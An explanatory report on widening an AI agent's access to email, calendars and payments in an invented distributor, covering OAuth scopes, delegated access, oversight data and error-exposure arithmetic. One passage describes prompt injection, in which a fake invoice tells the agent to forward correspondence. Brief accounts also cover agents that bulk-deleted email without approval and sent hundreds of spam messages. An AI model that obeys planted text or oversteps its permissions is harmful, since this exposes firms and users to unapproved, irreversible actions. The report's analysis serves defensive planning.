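# Widening an AI agent's access to email, calendars, billing and outbound messages

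## What an agent's access consists of

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. In an office, these are mostly tools the staff already use, such as the mailbox, the calendar and the accounting system. Companies often begin by letting an agent read messages and write drafts. Some later let it change calendars, send messages, pay bills and work unsupervised. Each extension also gives the agent a new way to make mistakes.

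In an invented example, a wholesale distributor with 60 employees has an agent that works in its accounts mailbox, the shared address where suppliers send invoices and questions. On an ordinary day, 80 messages go out from the mailbox and 50 supplier invoices come in. The invoices average $2,000 each, or about $100,000 a day in total. These figures are illustrative.

### The path of a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot reach a mailbox by itself. A program around it, the runtime, turns some of that text into actions. The runtime waits for an event, such as a typed request, an incoming message or a scheduled time. It then sends the model the agent's standing instructions, the request, any stored memory and a description of each available tool. The model returns a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The runtime executes the call,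 adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its limit on steps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle in a family of open-source agents, and the same outline fits commercial products.

Suppose a supplier writes to ask about an unpaid invoice, and a clerk at the distributor tells the agent to "answer this supplier and book a call". The request then goes through these steps.

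1. The model proposes a search for the supplier's messages. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, a guide to connecting agents to Gmail, gives the name of this tool as `search_threads`; a companion tool, `get_thread`, fetches the text.
2. The runtime hands the call to the connector, the software link through which an agent reads from or acts in another service. The connector presents a credential, usually an access token, which is a string of characters that the service issued when somebody consented to the connection.
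3. The mail service checks which account the token stands for and which scopes it carries. A scope is a named permission that a service attaches to a connection, such as reading mail or sending mail. If the token covers reading, the service returns the messages; otherwise it returns an error.
4. The runtime adds the supplier's message to the text in front of the model, which now proposes a look at the calendar. The calendar service makes a check of its own.
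5. The model proposes a new calendar event for Thursday. This call changes something, so the service looks for a scope that permits editing. The approval setting, which is the rule that decides when the agent must ask a person before using access it already has, may also hold the call until the clerk confirms it.
6. The model proposes a reply to the supplier, which needs a scope that permits sending and may need a second confirmation. The agent then reports back to the clerk.

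One short instruction has produced at least five tool calls, and the service has checked each of them, but only coarsely. The mail service can verify that the token permits sending, but not that the clerk intended this reply, with its promise about a payment date. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that somebody should check at the time of each call whether the right person authorised that particular action, and that a valid credential does not establish this.

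The calls also succeed or fail separately. If the calendar event goes through but the reply does not, the supplier may receive an invitation with no explanation. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* advises users to check Outlook before trying to send again, because an error message does not confirm that nothing changed.

The fourth step adds a different risk, because the model now reads an outsider's message alongside the clerk's request. Prompt injection is text in a message, file or page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. A false invoice might include a line telling the agent to forward the month's correspondence to another address, and the resulting call would carry a valid token. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization, since it lets a stranger act with the user's authority. The weakness is common. Pirch and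 colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context.

### How Google and Microsoft divide mail and calendars into scopes

Google and Microsoft both split mailbox access into several scopes, but they divide it differently. The table below lists the scopes relevant to the clerk's request. The Gmail scopes come from Google's own list, and Microsoft's mail and calendar scopes come from its permissions reference. The scope for reading a Google calendar comes from Google's guide to its Workspace connectors, and the scope for editing one comes from *Google OAuth Scopes*, documentation by the software vendor Procesio.

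| Task | Google scope | Microsoft scope |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts | `gmail.compose` (also sends) | `Mail.ReadWrite` (also changes and deletes mail; does not send) |
| Change existing mail | `gmail.modify` (also reads, drafts and sends) | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Send mail | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Read calendar events | `calendar.events.readonly` | `Calendars.Read` |
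| Create or edit events | `calendar.events` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` (also deletes events) |

The row on drafts matters most to a firm that is just starting. Google describes `gmail.compose` as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails", and no scope on its list allows drafting without sending, although `gmail.send` allows sending without drafting. A distributor that uses Gmail and wants the agent to write drafts for a clerk to send therefore has to grant a scope that also lets the agent send, and block sending by some other means.

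Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` scope lets a program create, read, update and delete messages, but Microsoft states that it does not include permission to send them. An agent with only this scope can save a reply in the drafts folder but cannot send it. The scope also allows the agent to delete messages, so one that only needs to write drafts could delete a supplier's invoice.

Calendar editing also combines several permissions. `Calendars.ReadWrite` lets an agent create, read, update and delete events, and Microsoft lists no narrower calendar scope that would let it add events without being able to change or delete others. An agent that can book a call can therefore also cancel any meeting in that calendar. Read access is available in narrower scopes. `Calendars.ReadBasic` omits the body and attachments of an event, and Google has a scope for free and busy times. Google's Workspace guide mentions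 scheduling meetings among the things an agent can do, but its instructions to developers include only read-only calendar scopes. A token with only those scopes could be used to find a free hour but should not be able to book it.

Mail and calendar permissions are separate. Nylas notes in its developer documentation on Google's scopes that an application that only uses the calendar never needs to request a Gmail scope. The clerk's request needs both, and a firm can grant mail access months before calendar access.

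Some scopes allow more than their names suggest. `gmail.settings.basic` lets an agent create mail filters, which keep sorting incoming messages after the agent's task has ended. The broadest Gmail scope, listed only as the mail service's address, adds the ability to delete messages permanently without moving them to the trash first. Google tells developers to request this scope only if they need that ability.

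Google also sorts its scopes into non-sensitive, sensitive and restricted. These labels reflect how much user data a scope opens up and how strictly Google vets the applications that ask for it. A manager could easily misread them as a ranking of danger, but they do not measure how much an action could harm the firm. `gmail.readonly` is restricted, while `gmail.send`, which is all an agent needs to email a supplier a mistaken promise, is in the lower sensitive category.

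The maker of a connector often chooses its scopes, and the customer accepts them as a set. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted read-only access to Gmail but found that the connection failed unless he granted every permission the tool requested. Another user explained that the built-in connection automatically adds `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose`, so read-only access requires a custom connection. This is only one forum exchange, but it shows why an administrator should read the consent screen rather than rely on the product description.

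### Four decisions about access

Choosing scopes is one of four separate decisions about an agent's access, so scopes determine only part of what it can do. Different people often make these decisions, and a firm that has made one may believe it has made all four.

The account an agent is connected to determines which mailboxes and calendars it can reach. For a shared mailbox, OpenAI instructs users to connect a Microsoft account that already has access to it, because ChatGPT cannot grant that access.

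Depending on the permission and company policy, the user or an administrator of the mail system decides which scopes the service grants to the connection, but they may not be able to choose scopes individually. According to OpenAI, the final Microsoft screen for approving ChatGPT's request has no checkbox for each permission, so the administrator must accept or cancel the whole request. To remove a required permission, the firm must first switch off every action that depends on it.

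The administrator of the agent product separately decides which actions it offers, and may have had no contact with the administrator of the mail system. OpenAI says that approving a Microsoft permission does not enable any action in ChatGPT. ChatGPT administrators can switch individual read and write actions on or off. When OpenAI adds new actions, they can enable all of them, enable only the read actions, or leave them all disabled.

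The last of the four is the approval setting, which applies to access the agent already has. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, agents by default ask every time before taking an action that changes something, but a builder can relax this setting. Google puts a similar check in the connector itself, which can ask the user to confirm before the agent sends an email or modifies a shared calendar event. Google says that a user's confirmation cannot override an administrator's block.

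An agent can take an action only if an administrator has enabled it and the service has granted the scope for it. If the action is enabled but the scope is missing, users see an error, as OpenAI warns in its guidance on Google apps. If the token has a scope that no enabled action uses, nothing fails, so the mismatch is harder to notice. The unused permission stays on the token, and the agent can use it once somebody enables a matching action.

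An earlier version of Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* listed nine tools for searching, reading, labeling and drafting emails, but none for sending them. It nevertheless listed `gmail.compose`, which permits sending, as a scope to request. The current version lists thirty tools, including `send_message`, `reply` and `forward`, and adds `gmail.modify` to the scopes. A firm that followed the earlier guide and thought of its agent as "draft only" had already granted it permission to send. The agent could not send only because it had no tool for doing so.

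A written instruction does not limit an agent's access. The distributor might add "never email a supplier without checking with accounts" to the agent's standing instructions, and the model would probably comply most of the time. But Pirch and colleagues note that such guidance works only through the model, so later text in the same context can override it. An agent that lacks a permission scope cannot take the actions that scope covers, whatever the model has read.

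### Delegated access and agent-owned accounts

The choice of account deserves a closer look, because the same scope can cover one mailbox or every mailbox in the company.

With delegated access, an agent acts through a particular person's account and can do only what both its scopes and that person's own rights allow. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read all files on behalf of an employee called Tom can read only the files Tom can already open. A scope named `offline_access` lets an application keep using the data while the user is away, so an agent can work through a person's account without that person being present.

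An agent-owned account is an account or shared connection that belongs to the agent, no matter who starts the task. Everyone who uses the agent therefore acts with the agent's rights, even if they have fewer rights themselves. A warehouse supervisor at the distributor who cannot open the accounts mailbox could ask the agent what a supplier charges and get an answer. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses authority that the person making the request does not have. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a central difficulty of agents that use tools.

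The worst arrangement is a shared connection that an employee sets up with a personal account. If the distributor's finance manager did this, colleagues could read her mail and send messages in her name by asking the agent. OpenAI warns builders about this and recommends a service account, which is created for a program rather than a person, with access only to what the agent needs.

An agent with its own identity can still have broad access. Microsoft also has application permissions, which let a program act with no signed-in user, so no person's rights limit what it can reach. Microsoft says the application version of `Mail.Read` lets a program read mail in all mailboxes, and the application version of `Mail.Send` lets it send mail as any user. Only an administrator can consent to these permissions, and the administrator can add a policy that limits the program to named mailboxes. If the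 distributor's administrator forgot that policy, an agent meant for one accounts mailbox could read the mail of all 60 employees.

Delegated access can also be broader than an agent needs. The delegated scope for shared mailboxes, `Mail.Read.Shared`, covers both the user's own mail and the shared mail. An agent that reaches the accounts mailbox through the finance manager's account can therefore also read her private correspondence, including payroll questions. A service account with rights only to the accounts mailbox avoids this.

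Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task needs. The smallest scope is not always enough. Microsoft gives the example of a scheduling application that needs `Calendars.ReadWrite`, rather than read access alone, because it must write jobs into a user's calendar. The principle also applies to how long access lasts, since access can be temporary.

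The distributor's first task for the agent is to read supplier mail and draft replies. Under least privilege, the agent would do this through a service account limited to the accounts mailbox. With Microsoft mail, the account would have permission to read and write messages there, but not `Mail.Send`, and would have no calendar scope until the firm wants the agent to book calls. Gmail's drafting scope also permits sending, so the administrator has to keep the connector's send, reply and forward actions switched off and check the list of actions again whenever the connector gains new tools.

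## How organisations widen an agent's access, and why

The distributor's agent can now read supplier mail and draft replies, which a clerk checks and sends. Firms commonly go on to let an agent change records and calendars, then send messages, then spend money, and finally run unattended. This order is a rule of thumb rather than a measured pattern, but it makes sense because each new permission leaves a person with one small manual task, which becomes the next candidate for automation.

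### The usual sequence

At the distributor, the six steps would look like this.

1. The agent reads the mailbox. The clerk no longer searches for old invoices or works through long threads. She still writes every reply, often retyping facts that the agent has just found, so she asks for drafts.
2. The agent drafts replies. The clerk no longer composes routine messages, but she has to open, check and send each one. If that takes a minute per message, the day's 80 messages take 80 minutes. When a draft proposes a call on Thursday, she also has to make the calendar entry herself.
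3. The agent changes records and calendars. Nobody has to copy dates, addresses and invoice details from one system to another. But the accounting system may now show a corrected due date that the supplier will not hear about until the clerk sends the reply.
4. The agent sends messages. Suppliers get answers in the evening, and the clerk stops releasing routine replies. Many suppliers are asking when the distributor will pay them, and the agent can answer that question but cannot pay the invoice.
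5. The agent spends money. Staff no longer enter payments for 50 invoices a day. Somebody still has to start the agent's work, so an invoice that arrives at 6 p.m. waits until morning.
6. The agent runs unattended. A schedule or an incoming message starts the work, and nobody watches each step. The pressure then moves to other departments, as the sales team asks for an agent in its own mailbox.

Letting an agent run unattended differs from the other steps because it may require no new permissions. The firm changes what can start the agent and when the agent must ask for approval. The agent can then use its existing permissions with nobody present.

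Some firms take the steps in a different order. Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), lists agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages. Such an agent works with little supervision but may only need to read email and raise alerts.

A firm can also let an agent send messages from the start but limit the kinds of case it handles. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that answered customers directly on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba gave it only standardised questions, which made up less than 10% of chats, and assigned a worker to supervise each conversation. The distributor could similarly let its agent send confirmations that invoices have arrived while the clerk continues to handle disputes.

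Some products grant several steps at once. With Gmail's drafting scope, for example, the second step brings the permission for the fourth.

### Levels and maturity models

Vendors and researchers have proposed several scales for describing how far an agent has progressed. Salesforce, which sells agents to companies, presented one at a panel it sponsored. The moderator, Goldman (2025), in *Agentic AI moves beyond hype*, reported its five levels in Fortune:

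- Level 0 covers assistants that retrieve information and respond to prompts.
- Level 1 agents also recommend what to do next.
- Level 2 agents carry out routine tasks within separate data systems, such as scheduling meetings and sending follow-up emails.
- Level 3 agents manage work across several areas, for example by combining sales records, support tickets and financial reports.
- Level 4 agents work with the agents of other organisations, which Salesforce regards as still largely aspirational.

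These levels mostly describe how many systems an agent can work across, which is a poor guide to its permissions. Scheduling a meeting and emailing a customer both belong to Level 2, so an administrator can't tell from the level whether an agent can send email. Paying bills has no level of its own, and an agent confined to one accounting system could pay the distributor's $100,000 of daily invoices without reaching Level 3.

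On the same panel, Nicholas Stevens of the property company Zillow described how its tools for estate agents take on more work over time, starting with summarising calls and drafting messages, and later sending pre-approval letters or booking tours. Stevens said this depends on trust as well as technology, because estate agents hand over more once the system has learned their tone and even their preferred emoji. A familiar tone is a weak reason to let an agent send messages, because a draft can match the clerk's style and still promise the wrong payment date.

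*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, ranks agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives direction while the agent leads, and an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

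The essay also separates autonomy, meaning how far an agent is designed to work without its user, from agency, its capacity to act, which depends partly on its tools. An agent with only a calculator that runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. One with many tools that regularly asks for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. Similarly, permission to send messages or spend money adds to an agent's agency, while an approval setting that lets it run unattended adds to its autonomy.

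A firm can therefore extend an agent's access or its autonomy without extending the other. The distributor could connect its agent to the payment system and still require the finance manager to approve every payment, which would make her an approver. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may stop paying attention and approve actions they should have refused. They also propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew these whenever the agent's tools changed, so adding a payment tool would trigger a new review even if the approval setting stayed the same.

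### How people loosen their control with experience

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, shows how control over an agent changes in practice. It uses data from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, where the company can follow whole sessions. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which customers connect their own agents to Claude. The company could analyse those calls only one at a time.

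By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can switch on full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's interpretation is that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, at first approving each action beforehand and later letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, particularly since prior approval may not involve much checking. Anthropic has reported elsewhere that users accept 93% of permission requests.

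Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that some users may simply be changing a default they dislike, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The fall in interventions is compatible with the rise in interruptions, which Anthropic measured per turn and across a much wider group of users. These figures are weaker evidence for other firms, because the employees work for the company that makes the agent and Anthropic used Claude itself to judge which tasks had succeeded.

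The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models are only part of the explanation, and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

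In the sample of customers' tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, but it tended to overestimate human involvement and could not always distinguish real actions from tests.

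The 0.8% figure would be a poor estimate for an office agent, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls and no other field made up more than a few percent. A coding agent may read and edit files hundreds of times in one task, so irreversible actions are a small share of its calls. When the distributor's clerk asked for a reply and a meeting, the agent made at least five calls, one of which sent an email. If those five were typical of its work, about 20% of its calls would be irreversible.

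Checking is also easier in software, where a developer can run and test the code before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as finance, where verifying the work takes more effort. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions and 235,000 people, but it is also about Claude Code. Neither study shows how often an accounts department could safely stop checking outgoing mail.

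### Access that grows without a clear decision

A firm can also widen an agent's access without deciding to move to the next step. In July 2026, Microsoft described a common way this happens. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it is quick to assign and the first task only involves looking things up. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires permission to make changes. The team grants broader access than it intended instead of designing a new role for that task, and rarely revisits the decision.

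Suppose the distributor gives its agent read-only access to the accounting system so that it can answer questions about payments. The agent keeps finding duplicate supplier records, and the finance manager asks for it to be allowed to merge them. The busy administrator gives it the existing accounts-clerk role, which also lets it change suppliers' bank details. Everyone involved agreed to a tidier supplier list without considering whether the agent should be able to change where payments go.

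Microsoft describes two similar problems, in which a firm grants an administrator role to get a pilot working and never reduces it, or grants temporary access with no expiry date. A firm that reviews each connection separately can also miss risks that arise from combining them. Permission to read supplier mail and permission to edit supplier records may each seem reasonable, but an agent with both can act on a fraudulent email by changing a supplier's bank account number.

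Microsoft recommends designing roles around small tasks, separating read and write roles, and requiring a new approval whenever the work changes materially. The company sells products for managing identities and permissions, and it does not estimate how often roles grow this way, but the mechanism is still credible because each decision saves somebody time.

Employees can bypass the whole sequence by connecting a personal agent to a work account. If company policy lets staff approve connections themselves, a clerk at the distributor could sign in to an assistant she already uses at home and give it permission to read, draft and send work email all at once.

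The firm would have little control over such an agent. The clerk would choose its instructions and approval setting, and the logs might be in an account the firm cannot open. If the clerk can open the shared accounts mailbox, the agent might reach that too. At least one personal agent has deleted its owner's email in bulk without her approval. Requiring an administrator to approve every new connection blocks the most direct route, although staff could still copy messages into a personal assistant by hand.

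It is unclear how common this is. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 41% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023. That suggests demand for such tools, but using a chatbot is different from connecting an agent to a mailbox. Surveys by companies that sell detection software deserve particular caution, because a high figure helps them sell it. A firm can get a more useful number by asking its mail administrator which applications have access to employees' accounts.

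### Adoption and effects on company results

Businesses widen an agent's access mainly because they expect it to save labour. Adoption of agents has grown among large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June 2026. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

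The figures are lower within individual business functions. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, an article on the same survey, 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as the year before despite wider adoption. Yet 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Both figures are respondents' own judgements about AI in general, so they do not show the separate effect of giving agents more permissions.

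McKinsey also found that nearly three-quarters of its "AI high performers" had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents. This could lead a manager to give agents more of the work, but it doesn't show that redesign caused the benefits. The group contains only 92 respondents, whom McKinsey selected because they already reported large benefits, and successful companies may have more money and skill for redesigning work. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning work.

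Surveys also vary widely in how they define adoption. Wang and colleagues cite another survey, of senior executives at leading companies, in which 35% reported having adopted AI agents by 2023. That is higher than McKinsey's 2025 figure for large organisations, probably because the samples differ and "adopting" an agent requires less than "scaling" one.

Surveys run by central banks and universities provide a check on those from vendors and consultants. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, uses responses from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, collected by research teams at three central banks and Macquarie University between November 2025 and January 2026. A summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives had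 seen no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, did find productivity gains, which varied by sector. None of these surveys separates firms whose agents only draft from firms whose agents can send messages or make payments. Studies of particular tasks are more useful for that comparison.

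### Measured results in email, support and finance

The strongest of these studies on email is a randomised trial by Dillon and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft. It included 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarise email threads, flag messages that needed a response and draft replies. The researchers used software activity records to measure how both groups spent their time over six months.

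Before the trial, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, or about 11%. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours. Time in meetings did not change, perhaps because one person cannot easily change a meeting without involving colleagues. The researchers could not see the content of the emails, so they could not tell whether the replies were better or worse.

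These savings came from the first two steps, while people were still responsible for sending. A firm that wants to justify the fourth step, permission to send, should therefore count only the time it would save beyond what drafting already saves.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which customer support staff received suggested replies during live conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average and by up to 30% among less experienced staff, while highly skilled staff gained almost nothing. Staff based about 38% of their messages on the suggestions, so they still made many of the choices themselves.

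Results from Alibaba were more mixed. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which AI assistance improved support workers' interactions with customers, but it found no improvement in resolving customers' problems. The tool also disrupted the work of the best performers.

Wang and colleagues tested the next stage, in which the agent itself replied to Alibaba's customers. Their randomised experiment in August 2024 involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats. In the standardised chats the agent could handle, average duration fell by 16.8%, but customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within a week.

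The agent finished only 35% of its chats without human help. Those chats were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by people, but their ratings were 0.858 points lower. When a worker took over because the agent could not solve a technical problem, the chat took 19.1% longer than usual. The worst results came when an algorithm detected that the customer was frustrated and called in a worker. Those chats took 40.8% longer, and the customer was more likely to return with the same problem. The damage was smaller when workers chose to step in earlier.

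Average duration fell by 3.2% across all chats, including those the agent never touched, or about 15 seconds on an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Ratings did not change significantly. The overall effect was small partly because only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the agent. Workers also received slightly better ratings on the chats they handled themselves, probably because they could give those chats more attention. Models have improved considerably since August 2024, so a current agent might finish more conversations alone. The experiment still shows why a firm should measure complaints and repeat contacts as well as time saved.

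For finance work, the evidence comes mainly from tests and opinion surveys. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 160 tasks, including data entry and reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree), set in 10 simulated companies. Mercor, which supplies expert-made data for AI development, built it with Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. The two companies argue that few existing tests cover real accounting work. They also cite a Stanford survey of 277 accountants, which found that AI had improved the quality of their work. Simulations and accountants' opinions cannot establish how much a real firm saves or loses when an agent pays its bills.

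## How each permission changes the size of a possible error

A firm can estimate how much damage an agent could do before granting it a permission. The estimate depends on five quantities:

- the number of actions the agent takes per day
- the error rate, which is the share of those actions that are wrong
- the cost of one error
- the number of days until somebody notices the problem and stops it
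- the share of the damage that the firm can undo

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists similar characteristics of tasks delegated to agents, including how severe a failure would be, how uncertain success is, how hard the result is to check and how easy it is to reverse. The paper classes sending an external email and executing a financial trade as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. Its list doesn't include how often the agent performs the task, which matters a great deal in an office where the agent may do the same thing 80 times a day.

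A new permission usually changes several of these quantities at once. When the distributor's agent moves from drafting to sending, it still writes 80 messages a day, but the clerk no longer sees each mistake before it goes out, and she can't take back a message that a supplier has read.

### Separate errors and repeated faults

Some errors have nothing to do with each other. The agent might misread a date in one message and confuse two suppliers in another. The expected loss from separate errors is:

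> expected loss = actions per day × error rate × cost per error × days until notice

A repeated fault is one cause that produces the same error in many actions. For example, an update to the accounting connector might swap two fields, or somebody might delete a line from the agent's standing instructions. Every action could be wrong until somebody fixes the cause, so the error rate drops out of the calculation:

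> exposure = actions per day × cost per error × days until notice

Exposure is the largest loss an agent could cause before someone notices and stops it. Both formulas give the loss before any recovery. To find the net loss, the firm multiplies the result by the share it cannot undo.

With a 1% error rate, exposure is 100 times the expected loss. A better model that cuts the error rate to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by 90% but leave the exposure unchanged.

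A low average error rate can also hide a repeated fault. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 payments over 100 days and gets 50 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, about 37% of two-day periods will have no wrong payments, and only about one in 300 will have five or more. But the same average could come from an agent that makes no errors on 99 days and gets all 50 payments wrong on the other day. A test on any of the 99 good days would find no errors.

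Once the firm finds and fixes a repeated fault, the losses stop, but correcting one separate error doesn't prevent the next. If separate errors affected 1% of payments, the distributor would make 125 wrong payments over a year of 250 working days, worth $250,000 before any recoveries. A repeated fault could cause almost as large a loss in two days.

There is some evidence that a single cause can affect many agent runs. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. One, AgentDojo, plants malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same type of external action, and never less than 48%. The types were broad, such as paying, sending or deleting, so matching runs did not necessarily do exactly the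 same thing.

In the other benchmark, τ-bench, repeated attempts at the same task also tended to produce the same type of action. This is weaker evidence of shared errors, because correct attempts would also produce the same type of action. For example, every agent that receives a valid refund request should issue a refund.

### Drafting, sending and paying at the distributor

The following figures assume that the distributor's agent has a 1% error rate on every task and that two working days pass before anyone notices a problem. A real firm would have to test its agent to estimate its own error rate.

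At the drafting stage, the agent writes 160 replies in two days, of which 1.6 are wrong on average. The clerk reads each draft before sending it, so an error normally wastes a little of her time. A repeated fault could spoil all 160 drafts, but she would probably notice the same mistake in the first few. This protection depends on how carefully she reads. If she missed one wrong draft in ten, a repeated fault lasting the full two days would still result in 16 wrong messages to suppliers.

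When the agent sends messages itself, suppliers receive all of its mistakes. Separate errors produce 1.6 wrong messages, and a repeated fault produces 160. The effect of a wrong message could range from nothing, for a misspelled name, to a dispute over a promised payment date, so the table below gives only the number of messages.

The cost of an error is easier to measure for payments. The agent pays 100 invoices in two days, at an average of $2,000 each. An isolated error results in one wrong payment of about $2,000, while a fault repeated on every invoice results in $200,000 of wrong payments.

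| Permission | Actions in two days | Separate errors | Repeated fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies | 160 drafts | 1.6 wrong drafts for the clerk to correct | Up to 160 wrong drafts, though the clerk would probably notice early |
| Send replies | 160 messages | 1.6 wrong messages | 160 wrong messages |
| Pay invoices | 100 payments | 1 wrong payment ($2,000) | 100 wrong payments ($200,000) |
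| Pay up to $20,000 a day unattended | 20 unattended payments | 0.2 wrong payments ($400) | 20 wrong payments ($40,000) |

A $20,000 daily limit on unattended payments, shown in the last row, covers about 10 average invoices and cuts the exposure from $200,000 to $40,000. But a person then has to approve the other $80,000 a day, or 80% of the normal payment value.

The $40,000 figure depends on the finance manager spotting the fault in every payment she is asked to approve. If she approved them without checking, the full $200,000 could still go out. If she checks them properly, she will probably find the fault on the first day and stop the agent, so the loss could be less than $40,000.

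The limit also protects against an abnormal volume of payments. The $200,000 estimate assumes that the agent pays the usual number of invoices for the usual amounts. A fault could make it pay each invoice several times or misplace a decimal point, and the loss could then be much higher.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a software engineer, Chris Boyd, who used the agent OpenClaw to email himself a news digest every morning, then gave it access to iMessage. Boyd says it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. An estimate of exposure based on one digest a day would have been far too low. A firm should base its estimate on the largest number of actions its systems would allow the agent to take.

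A limit on the size of each payment would not control the total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company that tolerated $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a limit on how often it ordered. When a sudden price rise prompted them all to buy, every order complied with the rules, but the total exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. On average, it reached 2.4 times the tolerance, and with 1,000 agents it reached 48 times.

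A shared budget kept the total within the tolerance at every fleet size, but it allowed only 14% of the orders prompted by the price rise and delayed routine orders once the agents had spent it. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a single agent's total could also exceed the tolerance. If the distributor required approval only for payments above $5,000, its agent could still pay any number of $2,000 invoices without approval.

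### Late notice and recovery

The next table varies the number of working days until somebody notices, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Days until notice | Wrong messages, separate errors | Wrong messages, repeated fault | Wrong payments, separate errors | Wrong payments, repeated fault | Repeated fault with $20,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 80 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
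| 2 | 1.6 | 160 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 400 | $5,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | 16 | 1,600 | $20,000 | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |

A firm that compares its payments with its bank statements once a month could take about twenty working days to notice an error. Even with the daily limit, it could lose $400,000 in that time, twice what the distributor could lose in two days with no limit. The daily limit resets each morning, so it caps the total loss only if somebody checks often enough.

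A payment error may take more than two days to be noticed. A supplier can reply to a confusing message within minutes, but may not complain about a payment sent to the wrong account until the invoice is overdue.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once their observed losses reach the company's tolerance. When information about losses arrived immediately, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When it arrived 50 steps late in a 1,000-step simulation, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, only slightly better than with no overall control.

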